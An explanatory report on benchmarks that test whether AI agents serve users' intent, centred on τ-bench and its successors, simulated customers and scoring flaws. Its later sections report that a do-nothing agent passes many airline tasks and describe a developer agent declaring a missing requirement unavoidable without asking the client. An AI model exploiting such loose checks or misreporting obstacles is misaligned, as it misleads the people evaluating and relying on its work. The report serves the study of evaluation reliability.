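# Benchmarks and user studies that measure whether AI agents serve individual users' intent

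## What it means to measure service to a user's intent

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that takes actions as well as writing text. It acts through tools, which are functions that let it search a database, change an order, fill in a web form or send a message. To compare agents, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the result. An older style of benchmark gives the model a question and scores its answer once. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists several ways agent tasks differ from this, including long chains of steps, surroundings that change in response to what the agent does, and goals that the user has only partly specified.

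That last difference creates a problem for scoring. If the user specifies only part of the goal, an agent can do everything the user said and still produce something the user did not want.

### Request, instruction and intent

Suppose a woman asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight from London to Lisbon next Tuesday, and it books one that leaves at ten past six in the morning. The agent completed her request, since she has a ticket. It also followed her instruction, since the flight is direct, on the right day and the cheapest. But it did not serve her intent, because she never flies before nine, as her past bookings show. A ten o'clock flight for twelve euros more would have broken the letter of her instruction but probably suited her better, though that depends on how she weighs twelve euros against an early start, which the agent could have asked her.

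An instruction is what the user tells the agent to do. A preference is a leaning towards some outcomes over others, such as this traveller's dislike of early flights, and she may hold it for years without mentioning it. The user's intent is the outcome a particular person wants, including wishes and limits they have not stated. An agent that works for a business must also follow a policy, the written rules that apply even when the user asks otherwise. For example, an airline's policy may forbid changes to a basic economy ticket. In one conversation in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents, the agent has to refuse such a change and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one, which the policy allows and which still gets the customer a different flight.

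Philosophers draw finer lines. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things an AI system could aim at:

- the user's instructions
- the intentions behind those instructions
- the preferences that the user's behaviour reveals
- the preferences the user would have if rational and well informed
- the user's interests, objectively speaking
- moral values

Bare instructions are a poor standard because an agent can follow them exactly and still not do what the user meant, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got it. Intent as defined here is close to Gabriel's second item, with the person's standing preferences added. It does not extend to the person's interests, so an agent that booked the traveller onto a train because trains are less tiring would be pursuing her welfare at the expense of her intent. As Gabriel points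 out, people can also intend things that are ill-informed or bad for them. An agent that helped them do those things would score well on any of these tests, so a high score does not show that the agent served the user's interests.

*Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works through five cases that show how a user's request can differ from their intent. In one, an American tourist asks a web agent to plan a week in Rome. The agent quickly produces a detailed itinerary but doesn't explain why it included some sights and left out others. When the tourist asks follow-up questions, the agent begins to misread what they want, and they give up and plan the trip by hand. In another, a client who has just bought a house and had a first child tells a financial agent about their income and goals and receives a full plan. After talking to colleagues,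 the client realises that they described their tolerance for risk incorrectly, but the agent cannot reconcile the correction with their original account.

These illustrations don't show how often such failures occur, but they do show two separate causes: people revise their goals as they learn more, and they often ask for a surface goal (an itinerary) in place of a deeper one (a sense of what is worth seeing). *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of professionals working alongside agents, also starts from the concern that human goals can evolve during a long piece of work, so an agent that performs well alone may not work well with a person.

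### Four substitutes for intent

Nobody can look up what a person wants and compare it with what the agent did. "Intentions cannot be observed", according to *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006), which reviewed research on spoken dialogue systems.

Behaviour gives evidence of intent but does not settle it. The traveller's bookings show that she flies after nine. She may hate getting up early, the first train to the airport may leave at seven, or the airline where she collects points may have no morning departures. All three explanations fit her bookings equally well, but they imply different flights once she moves to a flat beside the airport. Gabriel describes the general problem, which researchers call degeneracy: any observed behaviour would be the best choice under a large set of goals, and narrowing that set requires contestable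 assumptions about how rational people are. A record of choices also gives little evidence about what a person would want in situations they have rarely met, such as emergencies.

Asking people what they want helps, but their answers can be wrong. The financial client above, for example, sincerely stated a preference that was mistaken. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes between the preferences people state, the preferences their behaviour reveals, and the "deep" preferences that would best satisfy their values. The three can differ, and the deep preferences are the hardest to elicit.

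Researchers therefore score agents against something they can observe, and four such substitutes are in use.

Automatic tests most commonly measure service to a user's intent by comparing the result with an annotated correct outcome. The test designer invents a customer, writes down what that customer wants, and records the state in which the agent should leave the database. Because the customer has no wishes beyond the text, the designer knows the intent exactly, which is never true of a real person. However, the annotation can miss part of what matters. Yao and colleagues note that a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient", since an agent could send back the right item without the customer having confirmed the return.

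A stored preference profile lists the tastes and constraints of one person, real or invented, and the tester checks the agent's answers and actions against it. A profile can be out of date or inaccurate from the start, because values and preferences are "not necessarily stable or easy to elicit" (*What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 2026).

The tester can also ask the person who used the agent for a rating or a verdict. But people can only judge what they notice. In one case in Shen and colleagues, a data scientist receives a finished report with hundreds of lines of code and misses the incorrect assumptions in it. If asked for a rating at that moment, the data scientist might well have given a high one.

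The substitute measure that companies have most of is user behaviour after deployment, such as whether users accept a suggestion, come back the next week, or ask for a human. This measure is flawed because people sometimes do things that don't benefit them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of someone who clicks on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values. Logs can also be ambiguous, since they look the same whether a customer closes a support chat because they solved the problem or because they lost patience.

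### Simulated users

Testing an agent against an annotated outcome requires someone to talk to the agent as the user. In most current tests, a second language model, called a simulated user, plays this role. It follows a task instruction, hidden from the agent, that specifies whom to play and what that person wants.

The case for simulated users rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives, which *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) compares. Fixed collections of test questions are cheap and repeatable, but they don't react to the system being tested. Studies with real people show how useful a system is, but they are expensive, slow and hard to repeat because participants tire and learn. A/B tests, which assign real users to two versions of a system and compare the outcomes, give reliable measurements on a large scale. But the experimenter has little control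 over who the users are, and some users get the new version even if it is bad. Simulated users cost little, take up nobody's time and can give every agent the same tasks.

Testing a system on recorded conversations is difficult because the user's lines are fixed, as Davidson, Romeo and colleagues (2023) explain in *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue*. If the system under test asks a sensible question that the original system did not ask, the next recorded line does not answer it, and the scoring may penalise the system for asking.

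Simulated users are much older than today's language models. Earlier developers of spoken dialogue systems designed a handful of strategies by hand and tested each on members of the public, which took many participants and made every round of improvement slow. They wanted systems that would learn by trial and error instead, but no collection of recordings was large enough for that. Schatzmann and colleagues note that one system had some 10^87 possible dialogue states, while a typical collection had roughly one thousand annotated dialogues.

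Some of the earliest simulators followed deterministic rules, which gave them none of the variability of real people. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical one that chose the user's next act from the system's last act alone, by the probability

P(user's act at time *t* | system's act at time *t* − 1).

The model had no memory of earlier turns, so it could give New York as the departure city and then again as the destination. Later designs restricted the replies to sensible ones, or gave the simulated user a fixed goal and a map of every path the conversation could take, which someone had to draw by hand.

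*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a more compact simulated user, made up of a goal and an agenda. The goal holds constraints (a bar, serving beer, in the centre of town) and requests (its name, address and phone number), and it keeps the user consistent throughout the conversation. The agenda is a stack of things still to say, with the most urgent on top. At each turn the user says one or more items from the top, and each reply from the system can add new ones. If the system misunderstands and offers a wine bar, a correction goes on top of the stack, and the user says next that the bar should serve beer.

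The team trained a dialogue system on tens of thousands of these simulated conversations, then had 40 people hold 160 conversations with it. In 145 of them (90.6%), the system recommended a place that met every condition, although the speech recogniser got nearly 30% of the words wrong. This is good evidence that the trained system worked, but weaker evidence that the simulated user resembled a person, because finding a bar in a fictitious town is a narrow task that a system may be able to learn from a crude simulation.

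Researchers continued to doubt how closely simulated users resemble real people. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) reported that there was no standard way to build a simulated user and almost no accepted way to measure its resemblance to people. The overview *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) called the gap between simulated users and humans the major limitation of training dialogue systems on simulated users.

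Language models removed a different obstacle, the difficulty of producing varied and natural sentences. Davidson and colleagues gave a general-purpose model two example conversations and a goal, with no further training, and let it talk to existing booking systems. They wanted the simulated user to succeed as often as people do, and measured that rate by having eight people hold 1,165 conversations with the same systems. Earlier work had tried to maximise the share of conversations that ended in success, which rewards a simulated user for giving the system information more efficiently than a person would.

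τ-bench applied the idea to agents with tools. One advantage there is that a language model words the same request differently on each run, so that repeated runs also test whether the agent is consistent. The drawbacks are less visible than a passenger flying from New York to New York. Balog and Zhai note that current language models imitate idealised reasoning and lack the fatigue and limited memory of real people, and the subtitle of *Lost in Simulation*, a 2026 paper cited in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), calls them "unreliable proxies for human users".

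### Construct validity and predictive validity

If an agent scores 60% on a test of "personalisation", the score describes its performance on the tasks in that test. Whether it also reflects how well the agent personalises depends on construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. The concept comes from psychological testing, where it was applied to traits such as personality that, like a user's intent, nobody can verify directly.

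A test might give the agent twenty of the traveller's past conversations and check whether it then picks a flight after nine. The agent can pass by searching the text if one of those conversations contains the sentence "I never fly before nine", but it has to infer the preference if it shows only in the pattern of her bookings. Both versions of the test could have the same name and produce the same kind of percentage score.

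Predictive validity is the degree to which a test result forecasts the outcome with real users, for example whether users of the agent that scores higher on a benchmark get what they want more often. Bean and colleagues treat it as one of several features for assessing construct validity, but it is worth keeping separate because a test can do well on one and badly on the other. A benchmark whose tasks have little to do with intent might still rank agents correctly because stronger models tend to be better at most things, and if real customers bring problems that a careful test of intent never covered, that test might forecast poorly.

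*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) remarks that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself. In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts read 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

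## How τ-bench runs and scores a conversation with a simulated customer

τ-bench comes from Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents to businesses. It has two settings, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. In every task an agent talks to one simulated customer, and a program then decides whether the agent passed. Sierra has since built three successors on the same plan, so the details of a single conversation explain much of what the later scores mean.

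### One conversation from start to score

The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders, all invented. Neither the agent nor the simulated customer can look at it directly. The agent has 15 tools, including one that opens an order and one that files a return. The same call on the same data always has the same effect.

The agent also receives the shop's policy. It must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode. Before it changes anything in the database, it must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes. It can file only one return or exchange for each delivered order. The tools automatically block some mistakes, such as using a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but not all. In the airline tasks, for example, the free baggage allowance depends on the passenger's membership and cabin, and the agent has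 to work out for itself how many bags to charge for.

In one task that Yao and colleagues print in full, the simulated customer plays Mei Davis, who lives in postcode 80217. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She should mention both requests together. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also includes her mood: "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

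The simulated customer, played by GPT-4 in the original experiments, opens with a request. At each step the agent either calls a tool or writes to the customer, and the policy forbids it from doing both at once. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

In one possible successful run, the agent asks for Mei's name and postcode, finds her account and opens the order, which has already arrived. The shop allows only one return or one exchange per order, so she can't have both. The agent looks through the pet beds and office chairs in stock, picks the cheapest of each and calculates that the exchange would save $41.64. Returning the bottle would refund its full price of $54.04. The agent tells Mei both figures and she chooses the return. It reads the details back to her, she says yes, and it calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit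 card. Once she has nothing more to ask, the simulated customer sends a stop marker, which ends the conversation. The agent can take at most 30 actions, including tool calls and messages.

The scoring program then computes the final-state reward:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the database now matches the one the task's author recorded as correct, and 0 otherwise. For Mei, the correct database is the original plus one change, the return of the bottle with a refund to her credit card. The second factor, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed, which here means the character strings "54.04" and "41.64". The program multiplies the two factors, so an agent that fails either one gets no credit. An agent that returned the bottle but told Mei the exchange would save "about $42" would score zero.

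The reward doesn't depend on the agent's manner, the number of questions it asks, or the order of events. An agent that returned the bottle before Mei confirmed the return, and quoted both savings afterwards, would still pass.

### Why each task has only one correct ending

Comparing databases works only if there is a single correct database to compare with. Without the line about saving the most money, the simulated Mei might choose the return in one run and the exchange in the next. Both choices would be reasonable, but the program would fail one of them.

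Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction for the simulated customer, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the transcript, rewrote anything that allowed a second outcome, and ran it again. A typical gap was a missing payment method, which let the customer name a different card each time. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those the agent rarely or never solved. They acknowledge that tuning the instructions against one model's behaviour may have introduced some bias.

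This work is slow, but afterward a program can quickly score any number of conversations. The alternative is to have customers judge whether the agent solved their problem and specialists judge whether it followed the rules, which costs more and gives noisier results.

It also removes much of what real intent is like. A real Mei might hear that only $12.40 separates the two options and decide to keep the bottle. She might ask for an exception, or lose interest in the chair. In another task, a customer named Yusuf Rossi wants a full-size keyboard with clicky switches and a coloured backlight, and the instruction already includes his willingness to give up the backlight if the shop has no such model. People seldom rank their second choices before seeing what is in stock. The simulated customers have complete, fixed preferences, so the agent only has to draw them out and act on them. It never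 has to help someone who is still working out what they want, like the tourist planning a week in Rome.

The written preference also overrides what the simulated customer says during the conversation. In one failed run, the customer wanted a less bright lamp and preferred mains power to batteries or USB. The agent recommended the wrong lamp, the simulated customer agreed without checking its features, and the agent scored zero. Yao and colleagues call this a limitation of the simulated customer, but add that real customers also vary in skill and that agents should cope with it. The zero is defensible as a measure of intent, because the customer accepted a lamp that the instruction shows they did not want.

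### Reliability over repeated attempts

To measure how consistent an agent is over repeated runs, Yao and colleagues use pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded.

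For example, an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has a pass^1 of 6/8, or 0.75. For pass^4, there are 15 ways to choose four attempts from the six successes and 70 ways to choose four from all eight, so the estimate is 15/70, or 0.21. Its pass^8 is zero because it did not succeed in all eight attempts.

Researchers who test code-writing models more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

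pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks.

The same agent has a pass@4 of 1, because any four of its attempts must include a success. That measure suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the version that works. A customer has only one conversation with the agent, so they can't choose the best of four.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ widely on pass^k. An agent that always solves the same three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^4 of 0.75, while one with a 75% chance of solving each task on any attempt has a pass^4 of about 0.32. A company could send the tasks the first agent always fails to human staff, but it couldn't predict which of the second agent's conversations would fail.

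In 2024 the best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, passed 61.2% of attempts at the retail tasks and 35.2% at the airline tasks. Its retail pass^8, the chance of passing the same task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, a 61% success rate would have given a pass^8 of about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

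Those figures are now out of date. The top score on *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, is 56%, shared by two models from 2025. However, a companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the others had faults. For the shop tasks as revised in τ²-bench, the top score on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* is 91.9%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. LLM Stats collects scores reported by the developers themselves, and it marks none of the 23 results on this list as verified.

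### τ²-bench: customers who also have to act

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a third setting, technical support for a mobile network. The agent can't operate the customer's phone, so it has to ask the customer to do things like switch off airplane mode. The simulated customer has a mock phone with 30 functions, half of which read its status and half of which change it. The agent has its own tools for the customer's account. Some faults are on the agent's side, such as a line without roaming, and others are on the phone.

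The team describes the setting as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a Markov decision process, someone acts step by step in a world whose next state depends only on its present state and the action taken. "Partially observable" means that nobody sees the whole state, and "decentralised" means that several players act, each on their own partial view. The parts are as follows:

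- The state S combines the account database, the phone's status and the history of the conversation.
- Each player has a set of actions, which are tool calls and messages.
- Each player has a set of observations, which are the results of their own tools and the other player's messages.
- A transition function, S × A → S × O, gives the new state and observations that follow from an action.
- A reward function, S → [0, 1], scores the state for both players together.

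Two more sets contain the possible messages and the instructions, including the agent's policy. The formal description shows what each party knows. For example, the agent can't learn that airplane mode is on unless the customer checks the phone and reports it.

The shared reward works well for fixing a broken phone, because the customer and the company both want it working. It works less well when a customer wants a refund that the policy forbids. Barres and colleagues suggest that the framework could also cover competitive conversations, such as haggling over a subscription, but the telecom tasks are all troubleshooting.

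A program builds these tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it, one or more functions that repair it, and a check that the repair worked. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which the team sampled 114. The score depends only on the checks, such as whether the phone has service again. This is closer to the customer's intent than a comparison with one recorded database, since any route to a working phone counts.

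To find out why agents fail, Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks in three modes. In the default mode, the agent guides the customer. In the "No-User" mode, the agent works without a customer from a written summary of the problem and controls every tool, including those on the phone. In the "Oracle Plan" mode, the agent still guides the customer but receives the correct sequence of steps in advance. Failures in the No-User mode point to poor reasoning, and extra failures in the default mode point to poor coordination with the customer.

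GPT-4.1's pass^1 fell 18 percentage points, to 34%, between the No-User mode and the default mode, and o4-mini's fell 25 points. Supplying the plan raised both models' scores, o4-mini's by more, so reasoning and coordination both mattered. The drops probably overstate the difficulty of guiding someone, because the No-User summary also gave the success criteria, while in the default mode the agent had to discover the problem as well as talk the customer through the repair. The simulated customer also made errors, which were serious enough to make the task fail in 3 of the 50 conversations that annotators checked. On long tasks the gap between the modes narrowed because agents working alone also began to fail.

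Results also depended on the type of customer. Agents generally did better with a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable using a phone than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. Both want a working phone, so an average over customers can hide how often an agent fails the less confident ones.

Developers now report near-perfect results on these tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, again unverified. If that is accurate, the weakness found in the 2025 experiments no longer shows up on this test.

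### τ³-bench: bank documents and telephone calls

In March 2026, Sierra released a larger version of the benchmark. *τ³-Bench* (Sierra, 2026) describes it as two new tests plus corrections to the airline, shop and telecom tasks. One new test requires the agent to search a bank's internal documents, and the other takes place over the telephone.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the bank. Its rules and products fill 698 documents, and an average task depends on about 19 of them. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use another 51 only after finding them in the documents.

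The simulated customers follow conditional rules. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer says that one of them has turned up in a jacket pocket. These rules let test designers change a customer's circumstances mid-conversation. The designers still decide the change and the correct response in advance, so the customer's wishes are as fixed as Mei's.

The best agent, built on GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of attempts, and no configuration exceeded 13.4% on pass^4. Searching was only part of the difficulty, since the best score rose only to 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5, when the team gave agents exactly the documents each task required.

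Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures into groups, so the proportions are rough. About 23% involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions. In one example, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and many agents assume the question is about credit cards and never check the other accounts. About 4% came from believing the customer too readily. In one case, a customer claims that the bank has approved all their disputed transactions and asks for the money, although the system still shows a dispute under review. The agent should check the claim, but many pay without doing so.

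Scores have since risen from 25.5%. ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026), a summary of Sierra's results, gives 37.4% for GPT-5.5 in May. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which reports that company's own runs, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7%, so even the leading agent fails almost half the time. The size of the increase is approximate because the testers may have used different set-ups.

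*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 shop, airline and telecom tasks into phone calls by giving the simulated customer a synthetic voice. The program exchanges sound in slices of a fifth of a second, so the customer and the agent can talk at once and interrupt each other. The caller has an American accent and a quiet line under clean conditions, while realistic conditions introduce varied accents, background noise, dropouts, coughs and remarks addressed to someone else in the room. The final state of the database still determines most of the score, but a language model checks what the agent told the caller, because people can say a number aloud in several ways.

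GPT-5 passed 85% of the tasks in text. The three voice agents, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, passed between 31% and 51% under clean conditions and between 26% and 38% under realistic ones. Sound quality explains only some of the gap between voice and text. GPT-5 could also reason at length before replying, which a voice agent can't do without leaving the caller in silence. Text models that don't reason first pass about 54% of the tasks, according to Sierra.

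Many calls failed at the start, when the agent misheard a name or an email address and could not confirm who was calling. Accents alone reduced the performance of xAI's agent by 38% relative to clean conditions but barely affected Google's. So with some agents, two callers with the same request can have quite different chances of success.

### τ^τ-bench: building the agent

*τ^τ-Bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"; Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026) is the newest benchmark in the τ-bench family. Unlike the earlier ones, it tests whether an AI system can build a customer service agent. A coding agent, called the developer, receives the kinds of material a real business would provide: manuals, support transcripts, spreadsheets, recordings and sometimes a half-working earlier version of the agent. It can also question a simulated client, who knows requirements that appear in none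 of the records. The developer has up to eight hours and never sees the test tasks.

The finished agent then serves simulated customers in the usual way. Its score is

S = max(0, average reward − p),

where p is a penalty for overspending. If the agent's average cost per conversation is 20% over budget, p is 0.2.

Across 53 building tasks, the best developer, Claude Opus 5 working in Anthropic's Claude Code program, scored 23.9%. Agents built by an expert scored 82.2%, but the expert had helped design the benchmark and worked from the correct answers, so that figure is closer to a ceiling than to typical human performance. The 23.9% also depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because Claude Opus 5 scored 5.9% on the 35 bank tasks and 72.8% on the shop tasks.

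Only 0.3% of the developers' actions were questions to the client, even though some tasks in the test left 20 to 25 requirements with the client alone. One developer searched three times for a memo about a minimum deposit, declared the gap unavoidable and submitted its work, when the client would have given the figure, $2,500, if asked. On tasks with a client, agents averaged 0.16 when their developers asked no questions and 0.50 when they asked at least four. Better developers may ask more questions, so the questions may not explain the whole difference, but developers could get the missing requirements only by asking.

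Here, the developer must discover the intent of the business that is its client. The people who will eventually talk to the agent have no say in how it should treat them.

### The company's policy and the customer's intent

In all four benchmarks the agent works for a company, which can affect what a customer gets. Under the airline's policy, when the airline cancels a flight, the agent may give certain passengers a certificate worth $100 each, but only if they complain and explicitly ask for compensation. A gold member who doesn't know to ask will leave without one. If the agent offered her one anyway, she would be pleased, but the certificate would appear in the database and the agent would score zero.

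An agent gets full marks for correctly refusing a request. Suppose a passenger bought an economy ticket three days ago without insurance and wants to cancel because his plans have changed. The policy forbids this, so his booking should still be active in the database. The agent passes if it refuses, even though the passenger didn't get what he wanted. An agent that did nothing would also pass.

The score depends on what the customer wants, within the limits of the policy. The shop's rules left Mei with two options, and her wish to save money decided between them. The requirement to quote both savings also came from her. The score reflects how well the agent serves the user's intent to the extent that the policy leaves a choice. The agent then has to choose as the customer would, get the details right, and provide the information the customer asked for. If the policy permits only a refusal,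 a pass shows that the agent obeyed the company.

Yao and colleagues reran the tasks after removing the policy from GPT-4o's instructions. Its score on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its passes there came from carrying out requests sensibly. Its score on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, so about two thirds of its passes there depended on knowing the rules. These results are for one model from 2024, and a newer one might rely on the policy more or less.

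The two parts also can't be fully separated, because knowing the rules often helps the customer. Yusuf wanted to exchange his keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The agent overlooked the rule that allows only one exchange per order and exchanged one item straight away, which left him unable to exchange the other. At the bank, a pending dispute blocks any increase in a customer's credit limit, so a customer who asks for both needs an agent that knows to raise the limit first.

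An assistant working for the passenger would need a different scoring rule. It would also have to follow the airline's policy, which it could not change, but it would know that the airline compensates only passengers who ask. If it didn't ask for the $100 certificate, it would fail its user, even though the airline's own agent passes by not offering it.

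## Errors in tasks and automatic scoring

A score can be wrong even if the simulated customer follows its instruction perfectly. The task may be ambiguous or mistaken, for example if its author recorded Mei's refund on a card she doesn't have. The check may pass bad behaviour, such as returning her water bottle before she has agreed, or fail an acceptable solution, such as telling her she would save "about $42" when that is all she needs to know.

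Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a trustworthy score. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and it should pass the check if and only if it completed the task. They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in their task set-up, seven had faults in their checks, and all ten left out information that readers need to interpret the results.

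### Mistaken and ambiguous tasks

The airline tasks in τ-bench contain many such faults. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied the transcripts of 13 models on all 50 tasks in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They first looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and on which stronger models did relatively worse, since both patterns suggest that the task is at fault. They then used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare each failed run with the policy and the recorded answer, and to judge whether the agent or the task was to blame. Finally, they checked every task by hand.

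They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty:

- In nine, the recorded answer broke the airline's own policy, for example by cancelling a booking that the policy says the agent can't cancel.
- In eight, the instruction was ambiguous. One depended on whether a travel certificate would be "wasted", without defining the word.
- In eight, the database or the scoring was wrong. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

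When the team left these tasks out, the average pass^5 across the 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The rise partly reflects how the team found the tasks, because removing tasks that agents nearly always fail raises the average whether or not those tasks are faulty. The higher average is therefore only as reliable as the team's judgment of which tasks were faulty.

A team at Amazon had already checked the same tasks by hand and independently for *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), and flagged 24. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, which gives some reassurance about their judgments. Both flagged 20 tasks, so even counting only those, two fifths of the test was faulty. The language models were worse at telling faulty tasks from sound ones. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, about a third of which Kirgis and colleagues judged sound.

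### Checks that pass bad behaviour

In one airline task, a passenger wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. The reward depends on whether the final database is correct and whether the reply includes any required information. In this task the database should stay unchanged and no information is required, so an agent that returns an empty message passes without looking at the ticket or the policy.

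Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Its airline score is higher than the 35.2% that GPT-4o scored in 2024. Repeating the tasks doesn't expose the problem, because the agent gets the same result every time and its airline pass^k stays at 38% for any k.

An agent that outputs all the data does slightly better, passing 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. It gains the extra passes on tasks where the required information is a short piece of text from the database, such as "4", because the agent's messages can contain anything else as well.

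These figures show how much credit an agent can get without doing any work. They don't show how far the scores of real agents are inflated, because an agent that reads the booking and explains the refusal deserves to pass. Agents that give in and cancel the ticket fail these tasks. But an agent that tells the passenger why a refund is impossible gets the same score as one that never answers.

The reward also relies on the benchmark's tools working as described. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) audited 34 tools that change data in four simulated environments. They turned each tool's description into a list of conditions and effects. For three of the environments, a program then called the tools and compared the data before and after. For the fourth, the researchers read the code. They confirmed seven defects.

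One error was in τ²-bench's tool for adding mobile data. According to the tool's description, the customer's line must be active, but someone had disabled the code that checks this. In a trial, the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80. To test whether the scoring would catch this, the researchers constructed 1,120 runs in which the tool added data to a suspended line. All of them passed, and they failed once the researchers repaired the tool. None of the benchmark's recorded solutions uses the tool on a suspended line, so the defect may not have affected any published score. But an agent could spend a customer's money on a line that is out of service and still pass.

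In another benchmark, AgentDojo, the tool for renting a car repeats the end time in its confirmation but never stores it. MedAgentBench, which simulates hospital records, has a tool that reports each update as successful although no record changes. Its designers disclosed this simplification in their paper but not to the agent. The scoring program checks only whether the agent sent the right request, so a pass doesn't show that any patient's record was updated. The audit probably understates the number of defects, because the checking program missed most of those that Bellibatlu and colleagues planted to test it.

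A check that works in its own benchmark can also give wrong results when another program uses it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reported such an error in 4,320 conversations between four agents and simulated customers on 30 of τ-bench's retail tasks. To work out the correct final database, τ-bench's reward function resets the database, carries out the recorded solution, and leaves the database in that state. This causes no error in τ-bench's own program, which uses the score the function returns and does not use the database again. Chen's program scored each conversation a second time after it had ended, so it compared the recorded solution with itself, and an agent that changed nothing would have passed the database check.

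Chen corrected the scores by repeating every recorded tool call on a clean copy of the database. Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, as 1,244 conversations changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass. The replay seems reliable, since it reproduced all 33,402 original tool results exactly.

### Checks that fail acceptable work

The opposite error is common in tests of agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers or each other's.

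The audit found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases, the agent had done the task acceptably but the check rejected its work. For example, one agent had to find which of a forum's top ten posts recommended a single book, and it failed despite correctly listing all five. In the other seven cases, the task was impossible. One task was to report the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery data.

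The rate of wrong verdicts varied by benchmark. The audit found none among 24 failures in WorkArena, which checks specific records in business software, but five among 23 in WebArena, which partly relies on matching the text of an answer. The rates for individual benchmarks are rough because the audit covered so few runs from each.

The 15.3% is also a share of failures, so its effect on an agent's overall score is smaller. Suppose an agent scores 60%, and the check rejected acceptable work in 10.7% of its failures, the average rate in this audit. Its true success rate would be about 64%, assuming all its passes were deserved, which Dong and colleagues did not verify.

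Tasks that depend on real websites can also stop working after release. In OSWorld, a test of desktop agents, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had broken because the websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

### Corrections and rankings

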